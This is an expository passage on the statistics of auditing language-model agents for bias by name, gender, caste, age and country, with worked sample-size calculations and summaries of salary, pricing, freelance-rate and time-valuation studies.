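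The placebo edit should be about as large as the identity edit. On one of the triage questions, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase grew from 5% of the tokens to 60%, so Yang and colleagues make both edits change the same share of tokens. For names, a natural placebo is another name from the same group. In some of the ranking tests in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave competing applications names of the same race and gender, and sorted the applications into made-up groups to measure how often the method produced a false gap.

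Temperature 0 removes most of the sampling noise but none of the sensitivity to wording. If the model is only slightly more likely to answer 30 seconds than 40, changing the order number in the prompt may make it answer 40 every time. Running both prompts a hundred times would then give the same ten-second difference each time, which is still only one observation. In the salary and pricing test by Nair and colleagues, matched outputs differed by 20.2% on average at temperature 0. Sampling noise probably contributed little to that figure, but placebo pairs are needed to measure how much of it any small edit would have produced.

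Lowering the temperature just to reduce noise also has a statistical drawback, since it can increase the variance between questions, which repeating the questions can't reduce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

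The placebo comparison can be too strict. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which raises the threshold that the identity effect has to exceed. More importantly, a small gap that always runs in the same direction can be unfair even if harmless edits move the output further in random directions. In one of their tests, for example, the model Qwen3-32B had to decide whether a biography belonged to a professor or a nurse. Making the person female changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But it lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit on average, and a regression that kept the sign of the change clearly detected this. Placebo pairs are therefore most useful for interpreting unsigned gaps, and an auditor should test the signed gap separately.

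### Repeated draws from the same name

The figure of 250 draws assumes that every draw is independent. This fails if the agent gives one name consistently longer timeouts than another name from the same group, perhaps because the name resembles that of a company in the training text. Suppose the auditor uses 20 names per group and draws 100 timeouts for each, and that the correlation between draws from the same name, $\rho$, is 0.1. This means that differences between names account for a tenth of the variance. With $k$ names and $m$ draws per name, the number of independent draws that would carry the same information is

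$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{2000}{1+99\times0.1}\approx183$$

So 2,000 answers per group are not enough to detect the gap reliably. More answers per name would not help much, because 20 names can give the equivalent of at most 20/0.1 = 200 independent answers. Forty names with only 15 answers each would give the equivalent of 250, with less than a third as many answers in total.

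Ignoring the correlation also produces false positives. If the auditor treated the 2,000 answers as independent, the standard error would be 3.3 times too small. The auditor would then find a significant gap about 55% of the time even if group membership made no difference.

Salinas and colleagues used this layout and chose 100 repetitions to balance statistical power against cost. The same arithmetic applies to their data, although they report that a few unusual names do not explain the gaps they found. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) treats the name as the unit of analysis in an experiment where models decide how much to invest in a start-up. Each run of a model on one pitch has 5,400 calls, but each of the six origin groups has only three names per gender, which Facchini acknowledges as a limitation.

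Prompt templates and test cases cause the same problem as names. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question and counts the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was just over three times the naive one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in tests of safety and political ideology, naive standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that also allowed for factors such as the phrasing of the prompt. On another dataset, the naive confidence intervals narrowed as the sample grew and contained the true value less often.

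A large number of answers can therefore rest on very few cases. In a side experiment in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) collected 784 salary estimates from GPT-4o-mini, all from eight résumés. The estimated effect of a male name and pronouns was $63, with a 95% confidence interval from −$563 to $729. The interval includes zero, but it also includes effects most of the size of the $899 gap that the same model showed in one of the main experiments.

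Names don't always have to be counted this way. If a company has exactly 20 customers in each group and cares only about how the agent treats them, the choice of names isn't random, and only the variation between repeated answers matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) draws the same distinction for test questions, between prediction noise, which comes from repeated answers to one question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Most audits make claims about groups of people in general, so they have to allow for both kinds of noise.

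### Pairing, averaging and reading probabilities

Suppose half of the variance in the agent's timeouts comes from differences between tasks, since a large download gets a longer timeout whoever requests it. If the auditor tests both names on every task and analyses the difference within each task, that half cancels. The audit then needs about 125 tasks, with one draw per name on each, instead of 250 draws per group. Pairing doesn't help if the auditor uses a single prompt, because separate calls to the model share no randomness that could cancel.

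Miller gives a general formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing two names on the same tasks:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $K$ is the number of draws for each name on each task. The variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ describe the noise in repeated answers, and $\omega^2$ describes how much the true gap varies between tasks. In the timeout example, each noise variance is 18. If the gap is always 1.5 seconds, $\omega^2$ is zero and the audit needs the 125 tasks just mentioned with one draw per name. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2 seconds across tasks, the audit needs about 140 tasks with one draw per name, or 27 tasks with ten. The second plan takes 270 calls per name instead of 140, so it makes sense only if tasks are harder to obtain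 than calls. Even with unlimited draws, the audit would still need at least 14 tasks.

Wang reports that, without pairing, two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Pairing reduced the required difference to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

Sometimes the auditor can read the model's probabilities instead of sampling. Suppose the agent only ever chooses 20, 30 or 40 seconds. For one name, the probabilities are 0.18, 0.64 and 0.18, which give the usual average of 30 seconds and standard deviation of 6. For the other name, they are 0.105, 0.64 and 0.255, which give an average of 31.5 seconds. The auditor can find this 1.5-second gap with one call per name, whereas sampling would take about 240 draws.

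This works only if the provider discloses the probabilities, and Yang and colleagues note that Claude's does not. Miller recommends it only for models that answer without reasoning first, because otherwise the probability of the final number depends on the particular reasoning the model wrote. It also does not reduce the variation between names or between templates, so the auditor still needs many of each.

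### What a yes-or-no answer costs

An auditor may record only whether the timeout exceeds some cutoff, or a benchmark may ask the agent a yes-or-no question in the first place. Either choice discards information. With a cutoff at 30 seconds, half of one group's timeouts exceed it, and a shift of 1.5 seconds raises the share to 60% in the other group. For a small gap, the number of draws needed grows by a factor of

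$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\varphi(z)^2}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers above the cutoff and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. At the median, this is 0.25/0.399², or about 1.6, so the audit needs roughly 390 draws per group instead of 250. If only the top tenth of timeouts exceed the cutoff, the factor is 0.09/0.1755², or about 2.9, and the audit needs roughly 730. At the top hundredth it needs about 3,500. A small shift changes only the answers that lie close to the cutoff, and there are few of those near the edge of the distribution.

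A model's own yes-or-no answers can be even less informative, because the auditor doesn't choose where the cutoff lies. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model's probability of saying yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85, but its most likely answer is still yes. On one of their triage questions, the smaller Llama model said yes for 99 of 100 patients. When the researchers simulated effects of known size on such lopsided answers, they couldn't detect the effects with two common measures of agreement between yes-or-no answers, however large the effects were.

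Sometimes a number's effect depends on which side of a cutoff it falls. If a server always takes 35 seconds to respond, a timeout of 34 seconds fails and a timeout of 36 seconds succeeds. In such cases, the auditor should count failures and plan for the larger sample this requires.

### Round numbers, outliers and missing answers

Models tend to give round numbers, so comparing medians can hide or exaggerate a difference. In the example with 20, 30 and 40 seconds, the median is 30 for both names, although the averages differ by 1.5. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) asked for an opening salary offer in the voice of a new employee and varied the stated pronouns. With GPT-4 Turbo, the median offers for "he" and "she" were identical, but the averages differed by $1,324. With GPT-4o, the averages differed by $809 and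 the medians by $5,000.

Averages of hundreds of bunched answers still follow a normal distribution closely, so the formulas above still work. Geiger and colleagues preferred rank-based tests because the salaries in their data were not normally distributed and varied more in some groups than in others. To prevent some of the bunching, Facchini's prompt tells the model to avoid multiples of €50,000. That may produce smoother data, but it also changes the behaviour under test, and a deployed agent would not have that instruction.

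Outliers can distort averages. In a group of 250 timeouts, a single one of 600 seconds raises the average by 2.3 seconds, more than the gap the auditor is looking for. It also raises the standard deviation from 6 to about 36 seconds, which could hide a real gap. In a salary survey one might reasonably discard such a value as a slip, but with a controller the program really would wait ten minutes, so the auditor should report results both with and without the extreme values. Keita and colleagues recalculated their salary gaps in 48 ways, including several caps on the highest salaries and a version that trimmed the extremes. They applied each cap to whole matched sets, so that it could not remove one version of a résumé and keep the other.

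Refusals and unreadable answers distort a comparison most when they are more common in one group. Suppose the agent treats both groups alike, but a formatting fault makes a third of one group's 20-second answers unreadable. Only 6% of that group's answers are missing, but its average rises to 30.6 seconds if the auditor drops them. In Facchini's study, only 251 of 248,400 responses broke the required format, but in one model's run they were concentrated among particular kinds of founder, and excluding them would have biased the estimate. Facchini recovered all of them with a fixed rule.

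Other researchers handle missing answers differently. Geiger and colleagues exclude refusals, which made up 2.8% of one older model's answers to the employee's question and 0.5% of its answers to the employer's. Salinas and colleagues replace the few missing values with the median for the same race and gender. Keita and colleagues drop any pair with a missing answer. For a controller, it is better to record what the software does when it can't read the number. If it falls back on a default of 60 seconds, that customer's timeout is 60 seconds. Refusal rates are also worth comparing between groups.

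The order of the calls matters too. If an auditor tests one group in the morning and the other in the afternoon, any change the provider makes at midday will look like a gap between the groups. Making the calls in random order prevents this.

### Many tests at once

Comparing six groups of names takes 15 pairwise tests. If the auditor repeats them under four settings of the agent, there are 60 tests, and about three will be significant at the 5% level even if the agent ignores names. Keita and colleagues ran 555 salary tests for each of two recruiter roles. Without correction, chance alone would make about 28 tests in each set significant.

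The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 60 tests, this raises the required difference from 1.96 standard errors to 3.34, so the timeout audit needs about 560 draws per group instead of 250. Geiger and colleagues could use a threshold of 0.05/100, stricter than they thought necessary, because they had about 12,000 answers for each pronoun in each comparison.

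The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no gap. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $0.05\,k/m$, and accepts every result up to that rank. This aims to keep false findings to 5% of the accepted results on average, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one. An auditor screening dozens of settings for problems to investigate further might prefer Benjamini-Hochberg, while an accusation against a particular company would justify Bonferroni.

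Neither correction works if the auditor runs 60 tests and reports only the best five. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore corrects across every pairwise comparison it makes, including those the user might otherwise leave out. An auditor can avoid much of the loss of power by naming one main comparison before collecting data, since that comparison needs no correction. Vohra and Ravikiran named one such test and corrected their 36 planned comparisons as a family. In one of the 36, Black job applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The difference was not significant after correction. Vohra and Ravikiran describe it as below the threshold rather than as zero, since a non-significant result does not show that there is no difference.

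### Showing that no material gap exists

A company can't show that its agent is fair just by finding no significant difference between groups, because the smaller the audit, the more likely it is to miss a real one. If 30 draws per group produced exactly equal averages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from −3 to 3 seconds.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be immaterial, say 1.5 seconds. Two one-sided tests then have to reject both the hypothesis that the gap is 1.5 seconds or more in one direction and the hypothesis that it is 1.5 seconds or more in the other. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the margin. If the true gap is zero, the test needs about 274 draws per group to succeed 80% of the time:

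$$n=\frac{2(1.645+1.282)^2}{(1.5/6)^2}\approx274$$

Suppose the auditor collects that many and measures a gap of 0.3 seconds. The 90% interval runs from −0.5 to 1.1 seconds, so the agent passes. With 30 draws per group, the interval would extend 2.5 seconds on either side, and the agent could not pass even if the measured gap were zero. A margin of half a second would require nearly 2,500 draws.

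Very large samples make the reverse mistake possible. With 5,000 draws per group, a gap of 0.3 seconds would be statistically significant but still well inside the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials and faced this problem. It reports the tightest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. For the 274 timeouts per group, that margin would be 1.1 seconds, and readers could decide whether a gap of that size matters.

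Choosing the margin is the hard part, because it is a judgement about harm. *Relative Bias* (2025) derives it from the ordinary variation among a set of baseline models, so a model counts as biased if it deviates much further than they do. But if all the baseline models share a bias, a model with the same bias will pass. Vohra and Ravikiran used the disparities published in an earlier study as their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. They can therefore say whether their gaps are smaller than the published ones, but not whether their gaps are harmless. For a timeout, the auditor could instead set the margin by asking how many extra requests fail when the agent waits 1.5 seconds less.

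Vohra and Ravikiran's results also show how much data such a claim can require. Their hiring ratings passed, with a bound of 0.084 points. Their first hiring rankings could not rule out a penalty of up to 0.174 positions, far outside the margin, so they ranked another 12,000 applications and brought the bound down to 0.052. They disclose that they commissioned the extra data after seeing the first estimate. For rankings in lending and medical triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so it remains unclear whether a penalty of the published size exists there.

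They also checked that their method could find a gap by planting some in the triage rankings. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. An auditor of the timeout agent could do the same by adding 1.5 seconds to every answer for one group and rerunning the analysis. This tests the statistics but not the prompts, because a cue that the model misses would still produce no gap. Yang and colleagues tested the prompts as well, by asking the model directly whether the patient was male. After they swapped the gender, the smaller Llama model changed its answer 87% of the time, which confirmed that it had registered the cue.

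## Experiments on prices and salaries

The bicycle question was one of 14 that Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 about purchases, chess, elections, sport and starting salaries. They wrote each question at three levels of detail, making 42 versions, and collected 168,000 answers. Later audits copied this design.

### What a numeric anchor does

At the lowest level, the prompt gives little more than the name and the kind of object or job. The second level adds a description, such as "2021 Trek Verve 3 Disc" for a bicycle. The third adds a number, called an anchor, such as the bicycle's $500 resale value in a standard price guide. The table shows GPT-4's average for white-sounding names minus its average for Black-sounding names.

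| Question | Name only | With a description | With an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer for a bicycle | $80 | $4 | $0 |
| Offer for a car | $2,308 | $24 | $146 |
| Offer for a house | −$3,152 | $26,818 | $263 |
| Salary for a software developer | −$1,340 | −$30 | −$20 |
| Salary for a lawyer | −$527 | $2,110 | −$340 |
| Chance of winning a city council seat | 0 points | 0 points | 7 points |

The bicycle gap was even wider when race and gender were combined. When the prompt included a name but no details about the bicycle, GPT-4 suggested offering $226 to white men and $61 to Black women. Few buyers would leave out those details, since they know what they are buying. When the prompt included the make and year, the race gap fell to $4, and when it included the resale value, GPT-4 suggested about $394 for everyone.

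For a house, the description had the opposite effect. The race gap was within the margin of error until the description was added, and then GPT-4 suggested about 9% less for Black sellers. A description gives a model relevant facts, but also more details to which it can apply a stereotype. Some answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with a higher price per square foot, although the prompt described the same house in the same city for both sellers. Similarly, adding a lawyer's years of experience widened the gap between men and women from $3,638 to $5,235.

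Anchors worked best when they nearly determined the answer. GPT-4 offered about 90% of the stated $500,000 for the house, whatever the seller's name. In the chess question, where the anchor was the players' ratings of 1800 and 1600, GPT-4 gave the first player a 0.76 chance of winning for every group, which matches the standard formula for chess ratings. The anchor for the council candidate was $300,000 in campaign funds, and no formula converts that into a chance of winning. GPT-4 gave the two groups of names equal chances when the prompt left out the money, but when the prompt included it, GPT-4 gave white-sounding names a 52% chance and the other group 45%.

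An anchor can also carry past unfairness into a new number. The anchor in the salary questions was the applicant's previous pay. In real life, a woman whose last employer underpaid her would report a lower figure and probably get a lower offer. The experiment couldn't detect this effect because the researchers gave every applicant for the same job the same previous pay.

Newer models have replaced GPT-4 and the five others in the study, so the dollar amounts are mainly of historical interest. Results were already changing between models within the study. GPT-4o, released in 2024, produced $150 and $181 for the bicycle, compared with GPT-4's $74 and $154, and it gave both groups of council candidates a 62% chance.

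### Universities, majors and the two sides of a negotiation

A gap in dollars is easier to judge beside the effects of other details in the same prompt. Geiger and colleagues asked four versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 for the opening offer in a salary negotiation between Google and a recent graduate it is hiring as a program manager in the San Francisco Bay Area. They combined four pronoun conditions, 50 universities and 19 majors, with each count including an option that left the detail out, and wrote every prompt in both the employee's voice and the employer's. They sent each of the resulting 7,600 prompts to each ChatGPT version 13 times, for a total of 395,200 queries costing $107.60.

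The version of the model mattered far more than gender. An employee who asked GPT-4o got a figure $20,088 higher on average than one who asked GPT-4 Turbo, released only a month earlier. (The paper's prose gives a smaller difference, but its tables agree on $20,088.) The side of the negotiation mattered just as much. GPT-4 Turbo told employees to ask for $22,907 more than it told employers to offer. For the oldest version, a GPT-3.5 model, the difference was $4,321.

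Changing the pronouns moved the salary by $1,060 on average, or about 1%. When the employee asked, all four versions suggested more for "he" than for "she", by roughly $1,000. When the employer asked, none of them showed a significant difference. The wording may explain part of this contrast between employee and employer, because the employee's prompt announces the pronouns in a separate sentence and the employer's prompt only uses them. The largest pronoun effect, $3,936, came from comparing prompts with and without a sentence announcing they/them pronouns, so it includes the effect of adding a sentence as well as the effect of the pronouns.

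The gender gap is smaller than the others, but that doesn't excuse it. The two sides of a negotiation have a reason to name different figures, and a difference between model versions affects men and women alike, but there is no comparable reason to tell a woman to ask for less.

University and major are harder to judge, because employers may lawfully take them into account. Geiger and colleagues used regression to estimate the effect of each, relative to a prompt that did not mention it. Averaged over the four versions, a Harvard degree added $7,100 and a Berkeley degree $1,858, while a major in computer science added $5,991 and one in history subtracted $12,558. The effects of majors need careful interpretation, because the prompt also states that the project requires expertise in the candidate's subject, so a historian and a computer scientist would do different work.

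Geiger and colleagues ask whether a university's prestige should still count once the employer has decided to hire the candidate. Their results also give little reason to think the models were measuring quality. Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter novels, added $1,397, slightly more than the University of Washington. Cambridge State University, which Louisiana closed in 1998 for selling worthless degrees, added $801. An invented major, Xyzzy, cost a candidate less than economics did.

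A university can also stand in for race, so an auditor who treats it as a neutral detail can miss bias. In the oldest version, a degree from Dillard University, a historically Black institution, lowered the salary by $4,495, and one from Salish Kootenai College, a tribal college, lowered it by $4,701. In GPT-4 Turbo, the reductions were $601 and $288.

The invented universities also work as a rough placebo. Each of the four moved the average salary up or down by between $453 and $1,400, about as much as the pronouns did. They aren't proper placebo pairs, since an adviser might reasonably mark down a university nobody has heard of. But the results suggest that a 1% gap is no larger than the effect of an odd detail. The better evidence of gender bias is that, when the employee asked, the gap between "he" and "she" was in the same direction in all four versions.

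### Freelance rates by gender, age and country

In *When AI Sets Wages*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai used real people's profiles instead of invented candidates. They collected 60,000 profiles from a freelance platform, in six lines of work including bookkeeping and graphic design, and asked eight models to recommend an hourly rate for each. The freelancers charged $23.60 on average. Every model's average recommendation was higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest average, $30.72, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest, $45.77.

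To test for gender bias, the researchers removed any names and gender indicators from the profiles and added a greeting that introduced the freelancer as, for example, Emma or Liam. None of the eight models showed a significant difference. With 60,000 profiles, even a small average difference should have been visible. But the test used only one male and one female name for each country, so for Americans it compares only Emma with Liam. *When AI is used to set wages* (2025), the announcement from the researchers' university, McGill, makes the broader claim that the models showed no gender bias.

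The result also depends on the instructions. In the detailed figures published for GPT-4o, the model still showed no gap when the researchers told it to adjust the rate to the freelancer's gender. When they asserted that women charge much more for this kind of work and told it to price accordingly, it recommended $45.56 for women and $37.29 for men. When they asserted the reverse, it recommended $37.03 for women and $44.35 for men. On a real platform, the operator writes these instructions and the freelancer normally can't see them.

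Country made a large difference without any such prompting. When researchers changed only the stated location on 10,694 profiles from the Philippines to the United States, GPT-4o's average rate rose from $19.07 to $39.40. The opposite change on 4,876 American profiles lowered the rate from $71.12 to $32.81. For one photo editor with more than 500 completed jobs, GPT-4o recommended $35 an hour in the United States and $25 in the Philippines. Its explanation for the lower figure was partly the need to build up "initial momentum" on a new platform, which would apply equally to the American version.

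GPT-4o also recommended higher rates for older freelancers. It recommended $25.21 for a freelancer who gave their age as 22 and $36.80 for one who gave it as 60, a premium of 46%. Most of the increase came by age 37, for which it recommended $34.07. The paper also prints a second pair of averages for ages 22 and 60, which doesn't match the 46% figure.

The researchers' prompt contributed to both gaps. It told the models to set the rate according to the freelancer's services, skills, experience and location, so a model that priced by location was following instructions. For the age test, the researchers also removed every mention of experience from the profiles, which left age as the best remaining clue to experience. Part of the 46% is probably a premium for experience that GPT-4o inferred from age.

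Cohen and colleagues then tried to remove the gaps by adding an instruction to ignore the trait. For the Philippine profiles, a polite request cut the American premium from 107% to 54%, and an emphatic one cut it to 25%. The same two instructions left the age premium at 47% and 43%. The researchers suggest that age is more deeply embedded in the models' training. The instruction may also have conflicted with the standard prompt, which still told GPT-4o to consider experience, although the prompt also told it to consider location, and the instruction to ignore location helped. An operator can't assume that an instruction that works for one trait will work for another.

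### Caste, disability and origin in India

RupeeBias, a benchmark that Nair and colleagues published in September 2026, covers the largest range of identities. It has 87: 30 regional identities, 24 castes and communities, 12 religious groups, 11 answers about disability, five genders and five kinds of place, from a large "Tier 1" city to a village. Each prompt opens with a sentence such as "I am a Dalit" and continues with the profile of a computer science graduate or software worker. The user then asks what starting salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge for a freelance job. In one version of the freelance question, the identity belongs to the client instead. The researchers wrote the prompts in both English and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online, for a total of 39,150. They tested nine models, switched off reasoning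 where possible, and told the models to reply with a single number.

Matched answers differed by 20.2% on average. In the table below, the first two columns show the size of these gaps, and Kendall's $W$ shows how consistently each model ranked the identities. The last column shows the correlation between rankings from different wordings of the same question, where 1 would mean that rewording did not change the ranking.

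| Model | Mean unsigned gap | Pairs more than 10% apart (English) | Kendall's $W$ (English) | Kendall's $W$ (Hinglish) | Agreement between wordings (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 25% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.8% | 19% | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 32% | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.5% | 27% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| GLM 5.1 | 18.5% | 43% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
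| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 52% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.5% | 64% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.7% | 49% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Sarvam 105B | 37.9% | 78% | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.08 |

Sarvam 105B, which had the largest gaps, is the only model in the group from an Indian developer. Language also affected the gaps, but not in the same direction for every model. DeepSeek's mean gap rose from 26.7% in English to 38.7% in Hinglish, while Claude Haiku's fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

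The benchmark's averages give some kinds of identity much more weight than others. It compares every identity with every other of the same kind, so the 30 regional identities form 435 pairs and the five genders only 10. Region and caste together account for 83% of all comparisons, and gender for about 1%. A model could therefore treat men and women very differently without changing its overall score much.

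Raises make up more than a third of the comparisons, and the measure enlarges the gaps between them. If a model's answer is a raise of 8% for one engineer and 10% for another, the measure gives a gap of 22%. If both engineers started on the same salary, their pay after the raise would differ by less than 2%. This may be one reason why raises produced the largest gaps in most of the models. The exceptions were Sarvam, whose largest gaps were in starting salaries, and DeepSeek, whose largest gaps were in counter-offers.

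The counter-offer result also shows that an anchor does not always prevent gaps. DeepSeek's gaps were widest on the counter-offer prompts, even though every one of them states the company's salary offer. The offer sets the starting point for the negotiation, but the model still has to choose how much more to ask for, and an identity cue can influence that choice.

Several models gave lower figures to a user with an intellectual disability than to one with no disability, on more than one kind of question. Many also recommended charging a client from a large city more than a client from a village. Differences by religion and gender varied from model to model. Claude Haiku gave higher figures to Jains than to Muslims, Christians or Sikhs, whereas Claude Opus gave similar figures to members of the main religions. Kimi gave its highest figures to non-binary people and its lowest to men, while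 Claude Haiku gave below-average figures to both women and non-binary people.

### Why Claude Opus had smaller but steadier gaps

Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the identities most consistently, although its gaps were less than a third the size of Sarvam's. Nair and colleagues treat size and consistency as separate kinds of failure and don't identify a cause. But the two can be connected, because random variation both enlarges unsigned gaps and makes rankings less consistent.

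Suppose that two models have the same underlying bias, each giving one group numbers that are on average 5% lower than another group's. Each answer also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 2% in the first model and 20% in the second. If the variation is normally distributed, the absolute gap between paired answers averages 5.1% in the first model and 22.9% in the second. The disfavoured group gets the lower number in 96% of the first model's pairs but only 57% of the second's.

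Claude Opus looks more like the first model, and DeepSeek and Sarvam look more like the second. So Claude Opus's steadier ranking doesn't necessarily mean it is more prejudiced, since it may just have less random variation hiding its preferences. But a steady gap is worse than a random gap of the same size for the people at the bottom of the ranking, because they can't expect the next answer to make up for the last.

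Even in Claude Opus, the order varied from prompt to prompt. With 54 prompts, a $W$ of 0.27 means that the average correlation between the rankings from two prompts is only about 0.26. The order was most consistent for place of origin, where $W$ reached 0.54 in Hinglish, and least consistent for religion.

### The missing placebo and the effect of a fairness instruction

Nair and colleagues didn't repeat any prompt and ran no placebo pairs, such as one that replaces "I am a Dalit" with "Today is Tuesday", so it is unknown how much of the 20.2% is due to identity. The confidence intervals don't solve this problem. They are very narrow (8.1% to 8.2% for Gemini), partly because the calculation treats comparisons as independent even though they share answers. For example, one answer for a Tamil user is used in 29 comparisons with other regions.

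The researchers also asked each question in two or three wordings, such as what salary to "expect" or "aim for", and report in an appendix whether the identities kept their order. The order largely held in Gemini and the two Claude models, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61 in English. In DeepSeek and Sarvam the correlations were close to zero, as they would be for unrelated rankings. Most of the very large gaps in those two models therefore probably reflect sensitivity to wording rather than a settled view of particular groups. Across the nine models, the order was most consistent for disability and place of origin, so the evidence of real bias is strongest for those categories.

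Another appendix compares the effects of identity and merit. For starting salaries and raises, most of the models ranked the profiles in nearly the same order whatever the user's identity, so a stronger record still brought a higher figure. For counter-offers and freelance prices, identity often changed the order as well as the amounts.

Nair and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps on the starting-salary questions by adding one sentence to the models' instructions: "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased." In English, Sarvam's mean gap fell the most, from 46.8% to 34.9%, and most of the other models improved somewhat. DeepSeek's gap barely changed, and GLM 5.1's grew. In Hinglish, GLM 5.1 was the only model that got worse.

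Without a placebo, these improvements are hard to interpret. The sentence may have reduced the influence of identity, or it may have made the answers less variable in general, for instance by pushing the model towards the same conventional salary for everyone. Either would lower the unsigned gap. Even with the instruction, Sarvam's gap was larger than most of the models' gaps without it, so switching to one of those models would have reduced the gap more than the instruction did.

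### When local wages justify a difference

Sometimes a difference between people in different places has an obvious defence, which is that wages differ too. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models how much money a user should accept for a one-hour delay to an appointment. They varied only the user's country, across all 193 members of the United Nations. For each country they made 49 offers between $1 and $25, and the model accepted or refused each one. A logistic regression then estimated the chance of acceptance for an offer of $x$ dollars:

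$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bx)}}$$

The value of the hour is the offer at which acceptance and refusal are equally likely, $x^{*}=-a/b$. This design resembles a controller more than the salary questions do, because a personal assistant authorized to accept offers would act on the answer. A low value harms the user if it leads the assistant to accept too little money for the user's time.

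| Model | Africa | South America | Europe | Variation explained by mean income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $16.80 | $20.70 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $3.00 | $6.60 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $1.60 | $6.30 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $6.50 | $8.80 | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $15.40 | $18.50 | 24% |

All five models valued Europeans' time most highly, and four valued Africans' time least. The two models whose values followed national income most closely also had the largest relative gaps. GLM-5.2 valued an hour in Europe at nearly six times an hour in Africa, and the true ratio may be larger because the scale went no lower than $1. In one of the three wordings that He and colleagues tried, Mistral valued an hour at $25 in every country, but that was the top of the scale, and all its values may have been above it and unequal.

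The argument for unequal values is that an hour of delay costs people what they could have earned in it, and that ten dollars buys more in a poor country than in a rich one. An assistant that applied a Norwegian threshold to a user in Malawi would refuse offers the user might be glad to take. On this view, a single world price for time would serve poorer users badly.

However, a country's average income is a poor guide to an individual's. A surgeon in Nairobi may earn far more than a student in Oslo, and an assistant with access to a user's affairs could look up the user's income or ask. The argument is also weaker when the party that pays makes it. European law sets compensation for a delayed flight by the length of the route, regardless of the passenger's income. An airline whose software offered African passengers less for the same delay could hardly justify this by their wages.

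Neither He and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues, who studied freelancers, take a position on which approach is fair. In the freelance market, Americans charged $58.76 an hour on average and Filipinos $12.41, although their profiles also differed in other ways. Changing only the country roughly doubled or halved the rate GPT-4o recommended. That may be a realistic forecast of what clients will pay, and a Filipino designer who charged American rates might lose work. But the client gets the same design wherever the designer lives, and advice based on the existing pay gap helps preserve it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that freelancers could hide their location from such tools. For American profiles with no stated country, GPT-4o recommended roughly what the freelancers charged.

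An auditor can test the defence that local wages justify the difference by putting the relevant facts in the prompt. If every prompt states the same hourly income and local prices, and the model still values an hour differently depending on the country, local wages can't be the justification. The same reasoning applies to RupeeBias, where the prompt gives a graduate from a village the same degree, grades and campus recruitment as a graduate from a large city. A graduate who writes "I am from a village" is describing an origin, so the village's wages have no bearing on what an employer elsewhere should pay.

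## Experiments on risk scores, prison sentences and other ratings

Prices and salaries are open-ended, but a rating of a person usually has fixed ends, such as 0 and 100 for a job applicant or 1 and 5 for the urgency of a patient's illness. An applicant who scores 99 can gain only one point, so gaps shrink near the ends of the scale. Models also tend to use only a few of the values, and many organisations turn the score into a decision by setting a cutoff.

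Suppose a language model scores a thousand loan applicants, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 60 out of 100. The scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. If the model takes two points off each applicant because of their name, the standardised gap is only 0.2, but the deduction changes the decision for 53 applicants. Approvals fall from 841 to 788, and refusals rise by a third, from 159 to 212.

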